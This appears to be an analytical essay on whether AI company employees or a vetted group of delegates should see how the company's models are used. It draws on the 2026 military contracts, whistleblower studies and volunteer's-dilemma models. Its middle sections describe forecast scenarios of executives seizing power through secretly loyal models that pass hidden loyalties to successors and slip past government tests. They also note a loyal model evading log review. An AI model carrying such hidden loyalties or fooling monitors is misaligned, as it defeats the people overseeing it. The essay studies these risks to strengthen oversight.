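# Who inside an AI company should see how its models are used: a few delegates or all staff

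## What staff can know about a model's uses, and why it matters

A frontier AI company, which builds the most capable models of its time, usually knows more than anyone else about how people use those models, but most of its employees probably know much less. One question in AI governance is how much of that information the company should share with its staff, and whether all of them should see it or only a few delegates who look on the others' behalf. This became a practical question at Google on 27 April 2026, when more than 560 employees sent an open letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified US military work. They feared harms including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, they wrote that Google could be sure of avoiding these harms only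 by refusing all classified work, because otherwise such uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

About two-fifths of the signatories worked in Google's AI division and a similar share in its cloud business. Roughly a third withheld their names. The number of signatories later passed 600. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) quoted another line of the letter, that AI systems "can centralise power". Google signed the deal within hours. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), citing The Information and other outlets, reports that the deal lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on secret networks for "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over the government's lawful operational decisions.

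The signatories knew about the deal before their employer signed it, but they could not expect to know what anyone would do under it. An employee can refuse, resign or speak out over a misuse only after hearing of it. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, stopped work the day after Google announced the contract, using up sick leave and holiday, and resigned that October. She was objecting to the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel, which were all she could see.

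### What the information consists of

Information on model uses means who runs which model, for what purpose, on whose instructions and with how much computing power, both inside the company and for its customers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives nearly the same list: "who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute". The list here adds instructions because the person running a model may be acting for someone else.

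Companies hold this information mainly in usage logs, which record runs as they happen, and contracts, which set out what a customer may do. The table below shows an invented log entry beside a real contract, OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI partly published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

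| Part of the information | Log entry for a run inside a company (invented) | Contract entry (terms that OpenAI published) |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs which model | An analyst in the chief executive's office; an unreleased model | The Department of War; OpenAI's models, in the cloud only |
| Purpose | "Media strategy, state legislature" | "All lawful purposes", within listed limits |
| On whose instructions | The chief of staff | The department's; OpenAI engineers with security clearance assist |
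| Computing power | 2,000 copies of the model for 60 hours | OpenAI published no figure |

A colleague who came across the invented entry could reasonably ask about it but would have little basis for an accusation, because lobbying is legal. Forethought acknowledges that some of the misuse it fears is hard to distinguish from ordinary lawful activity, and that a pattern may emerge only over many sessions. A reader therefore needs to see a series of entries and have some idea of the user's job.

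Staff who read only the contract learn what the customer may do, which is a great deal under a term like "all lawful purposes". They need the log to see what happened, but without the contract they may not recognise a breach. In some cases there is no log to read. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in a court filing that it has no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI says that it runs its own safeguards in the cloud and can check whether the Pentagon respects the agreed limits. If both companies are right about their own arrangements, the technical form of a deployment determines what staff can find out, regardless of which of them are allowed to look.

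A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the company's safeguards, and training methods help a rival to build something similar. A usage log doesn't help with either, but its disclosure can embarrass the company, break a customer's confidence or, in the worst case, give away a military operation. Some usage information can also help rivals. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of internal use can reveal proprietary workflows, and that figures on how a company divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy. Rivals who noticed a sharp shift towards internal use might speed up their own work. An employer has real reasons to guard information on model uses, but they differ from the reasons for guarding weights, so a secrecy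 rule written for weights will suit usage logs poorly.

### The danger inside the company

Military customers are one source of concern, and the company's own leadership is another. Forethought's April 2025 report describes how a few executives or officials might use advanced AI to seize power over a country. An insider power grab is such an attempt to gain illegitimate power using a company's models.

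One route is exclusive access to the most capable models. When Forethought's authors wrote in 2025, many employees of AI companies could use the newest models with few restrictions, and the public got a more guarded version some months later. They expect companies to restrict employees' access as models become better at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy. A chief executive could demand an exemption, citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security. Once models take over AI research, human researchers would no longer need access for their work. A few people would be left directing an enormous workforce of AI systems, with capabilities that nobody else could match and perhaps that nobody else knew about.

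The other route is secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model appears to serve the institution that uses it while advancing the interests of one person. Forethought's researchers describe a scenario in which an executive replaces engineers with AI systems that obey him, then orders them to make the next generation covertly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the company supplies systems to government and the armed forces, whose tests fail to find the hidden loyalty. The researchers judged that in 2025 nobody could easily have done this to a prominent model, because it would have taken a lot of technical work that colleagues would have noticed.

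This is a forecast, and its scenarios are invented. The authors say it depends on AI far more capable than anything available when they wrote, and they concede that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They hope that most would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only when they get the chance. Even a reader who thinks a coup very unlikely can accept a narrower point from the argument. Both routes involve running models, often at great scale, for purposes that do not fit the user's job. Such runs would leave traces in a complete usage log, and these would be useful if people other than the leaders could read the log and the leaders could not edit it.

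### Employees as a check

Forethought starts from the old observation that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. A company's leaders likewise need people to write the code, start the training run and negotiate the contract, and any of these people may refuse.

In 2018 some 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped that promise in 2025. In 2026 it signed a military contract despite a smaller protest, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) described the staff's leverage as apparently limited. Staff need to know about a use to resist it, but knowing doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. Google's employees knew about the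 2026 contract in time to object, could draw on several weeks of public argument over Anthropic's refusal of similar terms, and had the support of more than 20 directors and vice-presidents by the final count.

Automation weakens the check in two ways. The more obvious one is that strikes and resignations hurt the company less when AI can do the work. Forethought stresses this and recommends that employees keep some influence over AI development even after the company could do without them.

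Automation also means that fewer employees learn of questionable projects. At present, an employee often hears of one because someone needed help with it. Once a model does the work, nobody has to ask for help, and a log entry may be the only sign that the work took place. Information about model uses therefore becomes more important as AI replaces staff, but the staff who read it become less able to stop a misuse by refusing to work. They could still go to the board, a regulator or the press. The period in which employees can both see a misuse and obstruct it may be short, which is an argument for deciding early who may read the log.

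### What staff can see today

Staff see the most about research. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate the value of what company insiders know. His median guess was that a well-connected outside researcher who joined a frontier company would gain about as much as from seeing two and a half months into the future. He noted that companies limit which staff can see some work, but that becoming a technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between such an outsider and the chief executive. The median view among some company staff he asked was similar, but nobody has run a proper survey.

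The estimate covers safety research, model capabilities and training techniques. It includes little about who is running the models and for what purpose, so it doesn't show that employees already see half of what their chief executive sees about customers or colleagues' runs. Buck also expects the gap to widen if one company pulls far ahead, since a company confident of its lead has less reason to release its models or let gossip circulate.

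Little is publicly known about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Charnock and colleagues listed what developers should disclose, which gives a fair idea of what outsiders don't know. The list includes the tasks companies use their models for internally, how long the models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, which uses the company forbids, and roughly how many employees have access and at what level of seniority. Companies have disclosed a few details; OpenAI, for example, has said that its researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug a training run.

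California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used. Neither specifies what the disclosure must contain, according to the paper, and neither provides for disclosure to the company's own staff. The paper's proposals are likewise aimed at regulators, outside evaluators and the public.

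Charnock and colleagues leave a further gap that bears on Forethought's worry, because they define an internally deployed model as one used for "privileged tasks", those that shape the company's AI research or its infrastructure. That definition would cover a secret attempt to alter the next model, but not an executive's use of a model to plan a political campaign, unless the answer to the question about who has access happened to reveal it.

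Contracts with customers are even harder for staff to see. The employees who negotiated them know the terms, but their colleagues may have to rely on outside sources. While Alex Turner was a researcher at Google DeepMind, he looked into how large technology companies were helping the US Department of Homeland Security and was surprised to find his own employer in the department's public inventory of AI uses (Turner 2026, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*).

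The fullest public view of the military contracts came from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the news site The Intercept. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that each agreement was worth up to $200 million. One document listed OpenAI's deliverables, including "Mission Models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI says that the clause comes from a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it.

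The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and then said it was not the final text. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the reporters had asked only for final documents, and none of the pages was marked as a draft. In the later contract for classified networks, the passage under the same heading is entirely blacked out. OpenAI's denial may well be true, but an employee who wanted to check it would need the signed contract, which neither party had produced in full.

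Members of Congress have had no more success in getting information. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for work on classified networks. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking for the terms. In a letter putting ten questions to the defence secretary, she wrote that the department had disclosed little beyond the standard of "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026).

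Staff know least about what customers do with the models. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partner Palantir, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *US used Anthropic’s AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*. Anthropic told reporters that it could not comment on whether Claude was used in any specific operation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's military test?* If the report is right, many Anthropic employees presumably learned of this use from the newspaper.

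OpenAI has placed engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop" on its classified work. These few employees can see more than their colleagues, but the company put them there to help the customer and maintain safeguards, and secrecy law limits what they can share.

### A few delegates, all staff, or both

Under the usual need-to-know rule for sensitive information, people get only what their task requires. Three proposals would loosen this rule for information on model uses. Universal access would let every employee read the information. Delegated access would let only a small vetted group read it on behalf of the rest. Layered access would show that group everything and give all staff summaries, counts or answers to set questions. Forethought's advice leans towards informing many people, including a significant number of employees.

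A delegate is any member of the vetted group, whether appointed by management or elected by colleagues. An ombudsperson is a single independent official who investigates concerns raised in confidence. A safety council is a standing committee of employees, usually appointed, that reviews how the company and its customers use the models. Elected representatives are chosen by a vote of their colleagues, as on a works council or a union committee. A frontier AI lab may soon have representatives of this kind. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind's staff in Britain began a bid in May 2026 for what would be the first union at such a lab.

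No AI company appears to have compared giving access to a few delegates with giving it to all staff, so much of the evidence has to come from other institutions. Supporters of the two arrangements disagree on three questions. The first is whether a company's leaders could use appointments, rewards, pressure or control over what the delegates see to make them serve the people they are supposed to watch. The second is how much wider access would add to the risk of a leak, when AI companies have already narrowed internal access after earlier leaks. The third is whether colleagues who could not look for themselves would believe delegates who reported that nothing was wrong.

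## The case for giving all staff access

Nobody seems to have published a full argument for opening a company's usage logs to every employee. Forethought comes closest. Its researchers write that publishing all the information on model uses would be ideal if the only aim were to keep a small group from seizing power. They accept that national security, the danger of misuse or a company's intellectual property will sometimes rule this out. In those cases, they would have the company inform several trusted parties: "a significant number of employees", officials in the executive branch, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. They would also include academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists where possible.

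"A significant number of employees" means fewer than all staff. The researchers give no figure and do not say who would choose the employees, so a company with 5,000 staff could perhaps meet the wording by giving access to 200 of them. Their reasoning is that wider access lets more people notice a risk, learn about it and intervene. That gives no obvious reason to exclude any employee, so anyone who accepts it needs a separate reason to do so, such as the fear of leaks.

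There are four arguments for letting all staff see how the company's models are used. A whole staff notices more than a few delegates do, and leaders cannot bribe or fire everyone. Employees can judge what their own work contributes to. They also know what their colleagues know, which they need in order to refuse as a group.

### How many readers it takes to notice

The more staff who read the usage logs, the less likely it is that a misuse goes unnoticed. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of spotting a particular misuse, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 readers all miss it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often staff would recognise a misuse in a usage log.

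Permission to read a log does not make people read it, though. If 1,000 employees may look but only 50 do, each with a 1% chance of spotting the misuse, they catch it 39% of the time. Seven experts with a 30% chance each catch it 92% of the time, and matching them would take about 250 employees who read the log. Most staff have other work to do, so a company that opened its log and did nothing more could easily end up with only 50 readers.

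The calculation also depends on readers' mistakes being unrelated. But some misuses may look so ordinary in the log that no reader could recognise them, such as a run labelled "media strategy" that is part of a plan to take over a legislature. If one misuse in five is like this, the 1,000 readers catch at most 80% of misuses, and adding another 10,000 readers would not raise that limit. Seven experts reading the same log catch 73%. If the experts may also open the transcripts and question the user, and this reduces the unrecognisable cases to one in twenty, they catch 87%, which is more than the 1,000 readers catch.

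Supporters of universal access can reply that a whole staff is less likely than a committee to share a blind spot. A delegate would have to look up each user's job, and the official description might be misleading. The analyst's colleagues already know that he has never worked on media strategy, and someone in the finance team may know that nobody budgeted for the run. Staff who can discuss an entry can combine what they know, a possibility the calculation above leaves out.

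More readers also raise more false alarms. If each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly suspecting a harmless run, at least one of 1,000 readers will suspect it about 63% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for seven readers. A large company makes many harmless runs, and someone would have to sort the resulting complaints. Employees whose colleagues kept querying their work might well start writing vaguer entries.

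### Why numbers protect the readers

A chief executive might silence seven delegates by promoting, threatening or replacing them. Doing the same to 1,000 staff with access would be much harder, and the attempt would be hard to hide. The company's leaders also cannot know in advance which of the 1,000 will notice a problem.

This matters most if the dangerous project is small. Like Forethought, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, worries that a few insiders could stage a coup if a company has no internal checks. *Some reasons why the “ten people on the inside” might have massive trouble doing even cheap things*, an essay by someone who has worked at Google, describes a "company-inside-the-company", a project that only a small trusted group knows about. Leaders might set one up because they feared leaks or because they wanted power, and the two would look much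 alike to anyone outside the group.

The essay also describes poor information flow as normal in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people. If that is right, most employees will not know about most uses of the models, even when nobody is hiding anything. Universal access would then require a log that staff can search, because an open culture and a willingness to answer questions would leave most of them as uninformed as they are now.

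Giving more people access to the log does not help if leaders can edit it or run models outside it, because 1,000 readers will miss the hidden use as surely as seven would. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors with enough access to verify that the information is accurate and any redactions are appropriate. Access for all staff needs this check as much as access for a few delegates does.

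### Judging one's own work

The usual need-to-know rule relies on an employee's task to show which information the employee needs. This works for someone who designs a part for one missile, but it works badly for a general-purpose model, because an engineer who makes the model reason better has improved it for every customer.

Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind, joined in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids, according to Biddle. She began to question her role when she learned of Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies cloud and AI tools to Israel. Her own work gave her no need to know about it. In her resignation letter, she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have a net positive effect on society, a judgement that depends on how people use it.

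A delegate could have told her whether Google was keeping to its own rules, but she was asking something else. Employees also object to different uses. One may object to any military work, while a colleague may accept defence contracts and object only to domestic surveillance. A delegate who found a use acceptable would be applying one standard to both of them, and each might want the facts to apply their own.

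This argument holds even if no misuse occurs, so it doesn't depend on the detection figures. But an employee rarely needs to see every log entry to decide whether to stay, and a summary of the main customers and purposes would often be enough.

### Knowing what others know

If one engineer refuses to work on a project, that engineer loses their job and the project continues, but 100 engineers who refuse together may stop it. Suppose each of the 100 would refuse if at least 30 others did. The project can still go ahead even though all 100 oppose it, because none of them knows that the others do too.

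Besides reading about the project themselves, engineers need to know that their colleagues have read about it and be able to discuss it with them. Universal access helps with both, since everyone knows that all their colleagues can read the entry, and nobody breaks a confidence by mentioning it. Under a need-to-know rule, asking a colleague what she thinks of a project may count as a leak.

In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI to allow these uses. The signatories argued that the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI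 workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The letter was meant to address this by creating "shared understanding and solidarity", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, verified that signatories worked where they claimed to and let them withhold their names from the public. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reported an early count of 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, about half of them named. The total reached nearly 1,000 in March, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Many of them may have been waiting to see who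 else would sign, although news coverage could also explain the growth.

Organising across two companies made sense because a refusal at one may only move a contract to another. When Google gave up Project Maven, Amazon and Microsoft took over the work (Fortune, 2026).

Neither company granted the letter's request, and both still signed agreements with the Pentagon. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company's contract would include the limits Anthropic wanted. Pressure from staff may have influenced that promise, but Altman had other reasons to make it.

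The letter only partly supports universal access. Employees learned from it what their colleagues thought about a dispute that newspapers had already reported, and nobody needed a usage log to sign it. If only delegates had seen a particular use of the models, staff could not have written such a letter about it unless the delegates disclosed it. But once a use is known, elected representatives could count their colleagues' opinions at least as well as an outside website could.

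Staff who act together have had real power over AI companies, though automation may erode it. A Brookings commentary attributes this power to the scarcity of people who can build the most capable models. It mentions a case in which employees got their boss back after the board fired him, having threatened to leave en masse.

### Waiting for someone else

The main objection to relying on many readers is that each may leave the reporting to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Diekmann (1985) described it as a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everybody, but the volunteer alone bears the burden.

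Suppose n employees have seen a misuse. Each would gain b if anyone reported it, but anyone who reports it also loses a smaller amount, c. They decide separately, and each stays silent with the same probability, q.

1. An employee who reports gets b − c for certain.
2. An employee who stays silent gets b unless all the others stay silent too. The others all stay silent with probability q^(n−1), so silence is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average.
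3. In equilibrium the two must be worth the same. If reporting were better, everyone would report, and then each could safely leave it to the others. If silence were better, nobody would report, and then each would have reason to.
4. Setting them equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, so each employee stays silent with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), the solution given in Diekmann (1993).
5. The chance that all n stay silent is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

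If the burden of reporting is a tenth of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 1% for two people, 6.8% for seven and about 10% for 1,000. Adding people raises this chance, but never above the ratio of burden to benefit. Most of the increase occurs by the seventh person, so a committee is exposed to the same problem. The burden of reporting matters much more than the number of readers. If it rises to half the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 25% for two people, 45% for seven and 50% for 1,000.

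An employee who notices a misuse does not know how many others have noticed it, so combining this game with the detection figures gives a fairer comparison. The table shows the chance that nobody reports a misuse, either because nobody noticed or because everyone who noticed kept quiet. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Cost of reporting, as a share of the benefit | 1,000 readers, each with a 1% chance of noticing | Seven experts, each with a 30% chance of noticing |
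|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |

In the middle row, about ten of the 1,000 readers notice the misuse, but each of them reports it with a probability of only 23%, which cancels the crowd's large advantage in noticing. An expert who notices cannot count on any of the other six having noticed, so every expert who sees the misuse reports it. The 1,000 readers do clearly better only in the top row, where people lose little by reporting. On these assumptions, giving all staff access without protecting those who speak up is little better than having a good committee.

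A group can also escape the game simply by coordinating beforehand on who will volunteer, as a company does when it appoints a delegate. Diekmann noted that the game has other equilibria, in which one particular person acts and the rest do not, but that people usually cannot reach them without coordination.

### Sharing the cost, and differences in courage

Experiments give the objection only partial support. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, by Goeree, Holt and Smith, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But in groups of up to 12, it did not find that larger groups more often ended up with no volunteer.

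One possible reason is that acting together reduces the burden on each person. Weesie and Franzen (1998) changed the volunteer's dilemma so that volunteers share the burden equally, and showed that people should then be more willing to volunteer. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) lets each volunteer's burden fall exponentially as more people volunteer. Each individual is still less inclined to act in a larger group, but if the burden is low enough to begin with, the larger group as a whole can be more likely to act. This seems to fit a petition, since a company can easily fire one signatory but would find it hard to fire 600. It fits much less well when a lone employee takes a log entry to a regulator.

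People also differ in courage, or at least in how much they like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) put people in groups of two to eight and gave everyone but one member a $10 bonus. Any of the others could give up a small sum so that this member received nearly as much. Subjects had 30 seconds to decide and could volunteer immediately, but only the first volunteer would pay. Someone who only wanted the member to get the money would have waited for another person to volunteer, so volunteering immediately suggested a wish to be the one who helped.

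In the experiment, 15% of participants volunteered at once when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, and 36% did when it cost $1 and the experimenters publicly named those who paid. The researchers conclude that such volunteers can overcome free-riding even in large groups, unless the task needs widespread participation. This is a good argument for giving all staff access if the task is to report misuse, because one person is enough to do that. It offers less hope for a mass refusal, which needs many people to take part.

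Losing $4 is far less serious than losing a career, so the share of employees who would step forward at work may be far below 15%. But the rarer such people are, the less likely a small group is to include one. Even at 15%, a random group of seven would include none about a third of the time, and a company that appoints its own delegates could choose people it expects to stay quiet.

### Who exposed corporate fraud

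The best evidence on what employees do with damaging knowledge comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), a study of fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed cases that had been dismissed, had settled for less than $3 million or otherwise looked frivolous, which left 216. For each one, they searched roughly 800 news articles to find out who had first brought the matter to light. They judged for themselves who the whistleblower was, even when the press had already chosen one. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee the media had made famous.

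Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, 7%. Journalists and industry-specific regulators exposed 13% each. An earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), calculated that people and bodies with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules.

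Dyck and colleagues explain the employees' share partly by noting that employees often learn of a fraud as a by-product of their normal work, while an outside investigator has to search for it. This supports the idea that many ordinary staff can notice what the official watchers miss. But inside information made a clear difference only when the researchers counted every case equally. When they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, its effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The weighted result may be more relevant here, because an attempt to seize power would be a very large case.

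Rewards had a strong effect on whether employees exposed fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and many such frauds occur in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in other industries. Those who won such suits collected an average of $46.7 million.

Employees who came forward also risked their jobs. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, they did not give their names. Of those who did, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The researchers found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections had made employees more likely to come forward.

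The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many employees knew of a fraud and said nothing. Fraud is also plainly illegal, whereas staff might disagree about a model use that they could all see. None of these companies had opened its records to everyone, so the study supports the general value of employees' knowledge but does not measure what an open log would add. Its clearest lesson is about cost, which also decided the comparison between 1,000 readers and seven experts.

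### What holds back staff who know

Forethought recommends comprehensive whistleblower protection, with secure reporting channels, in case other forms of transparency fail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, also calls for clear protections so that the public can learn more than developers choose to disclose. Current laws protect far fewer disclosures than an employee with access to a full usage log might want to make.

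California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from preventing employees from reporting, or punishing them for reporting, a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to act, but not reports to the press.

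Universal access would give information on model uses to many people whom SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover. They would not cover a recruiter who reported the hypothetical "media strategy" run, because of her job and probably also because of the subject. California's general whistleblower law does cover her, but it protects only reports of law-breaking, and lobbying is legal. An engineer who objected to a lawful military use would have the same problem.

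British law covers more kinds of worker. To make a protected disclosure, a worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and shows one of several listed failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A use that is lawful but objectionable will often fall outside the list. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* explains that section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. However, a disclosure to a newspaper must meet stricter conditions than one to the employer or a regulator, and a disclosure that is itself a crime, as releasing official secrets can be, has no protection.

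Contracts can discourage even speech that the law protects. In 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind wrote in a public letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. A similar dispute broke out at DeepMind in autumn 2026. On 21 October Liguori told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left over the company's military work, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He also said he had formally complained about it in September without result.

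British staff checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, and on 3 November a spokesperson said that the clause in new contracts no longer applied after employment ended. Existing contracts did not change, and new recruits are still bound by the clause while they work at Google. Google also said that staff could raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels, but this is little help to employees whose concerns are about those leaders.

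Section 43J probably makes the clause void wherever it would block a protected disclosure. One employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* thought that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". It can intimidate them whatever Google intended, because an employee who wants to speak has to guess whether a tribunal would agree that the disclosure qualified. That uncertainty makes reporting riskier, and every reader of an open log would face it. DeepMind's staff asked Google to delete the clause from existing contracts so that they would no longer have to rely on an executive's assurance.

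## The case for giving access to a small vetted group

When a log is open to all staff, those who find misuse in it have no particular duty to report it and take a legal risk if they do. A company could address both problems by choosing a few people to read its records, making reporting part of their job, and promising in writing not to punish them for it. The stronger argument for using delegates is that they could see material that no company would show to its whole staff.

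### Records too sensitive for everyone

A log open to 5,000 employees can contain only what is safe for all of them to read. Before opening it, a company would probably remove customers' names, shorten the stated purposes and withhold the transcripts of what users asked and the models answered. It would also black out much of each contract. A few vetted delegates could read all of this in full.

The difference matters most for entries that look ordinary. A colleague who sees "Media strategy, state legislature" learns only that someone in the chief executive's office used a lot of computing power on politics. A delegate who opens the transcripts can see whether the model drafted press releases or compiled a list of legislators' debts and affairs, and can then ask the chief of staff who wanted it. In the invented comparison of detection rates, seven experts outdid 1,000 readers because they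 had this extra access.

Transcripts also contain confidential information. A law firm that pastes a client's file into a model expects very few people at the AI company to see it, and may have a contract that limits access. European data protection law lets a company use only as much personal data as its purpose requires, so a company would struggle to justify showing transcripts to every employee. An employee of the AI company who asks a model about an illness, or how to complain about a manager, would also not want the manager to read the question.

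Classified work is the hardest case. A company can seek security clearances for a few delegates but could hardly get them for all staff, especially foreign staff. Cleared delegates would have to obey secrecy law, as the cleared engineers on OpenAI's Pentagon work must, and might be able to tell colleagues little more than that they had objected.

### Knowing where to look

Delegates would also have the time to search properly. Suppose users start a million sessions with a company's models in a month, and 200 of these belong to one improper project. Seven delegates who each read 14 transcripts a working day would read about 2,000 that month. If they choose transcripts at random, they have a 33% chance of opening at least one of the 200. But if the project's sessions all fall within the 1% that use the most computing power, delegates who search only there have a 98% chance of opening one after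 reading 200 transcripts.

Anyone who knew about this filter could defeat it by splitting the project into small runs. The delegates would then need other checks, such as comparing each run with the user's job or looking for many short sessions on one subject. This is skilled work, much like fraud detection at a bank. Staff with universal access could run the same checks, but few would have a free week to do it, and they couldn't read the transcripts of the runs they flagged.

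Delegates could instead have a model read all million sessions. That would probably catch clumsy misuse, but it would be a poor defence against the secret loyalties that Forethought describes, because a secretly loyal model might pass over the sessions that mattered.

### A duty to report

Appointing delegates also changes the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone gains b if somebody reports a misuse but whoever reports it loses c. A delegate with a formal duty to report loses d, perhaps her job and reputation, if she stays silent about a misuse she has seen. Staying silent then gets her at most b − d, even if a colleague is certain to report, while reporting gets her b − c. If d is larger than c, she does better to report, whatever she expects the others to do.

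A company can influence both c and d. It can reduce c by guaranteeing delegates' pay and employment for some years after they leave the post. For d to have a real effect, someone outside management has to record which files each delegate opened, since otherwise a delegate who kept quiet could claim never to have seen the evidence.

Duty alone may not be enough, since the people officially responsible for catching fraud missed most of the cases in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of corporate fraud. Many of them worked outside the companies, and the auditors were paid by the companies they checked. Delegates would have better access, but they would still be paid by the people they might have to accuse.

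### Three kinds of delegate

Much therefore depends on who the delegates are and what powers they have. The table compares the three usual forms. It models the ombudsperson on the standards of the International Ombuds Association, a professional body, and elected representatives on a German works council. Safety councils have no common standard, so each has the powers set out in its founding document.

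| | Ombudsperson | Safety council | Elected representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The organisation's leaders | Management or the board | Their colleagues, by secret ballot |
| What they may demand | Any information and a talk with anyone, as far as the law allows | Whatever the founding document lists | Information and documents that their legal tasks require |
| Whom they tell | Leaders, about general trends; nobody about an individual without permission | Usually the chief executive or the board | The employer and one another; colleagues too, except about business secrets |
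| What they can stop | Nothing | Anything from nothing to the release of a model | Some workplace measures, but not a customer's contract |

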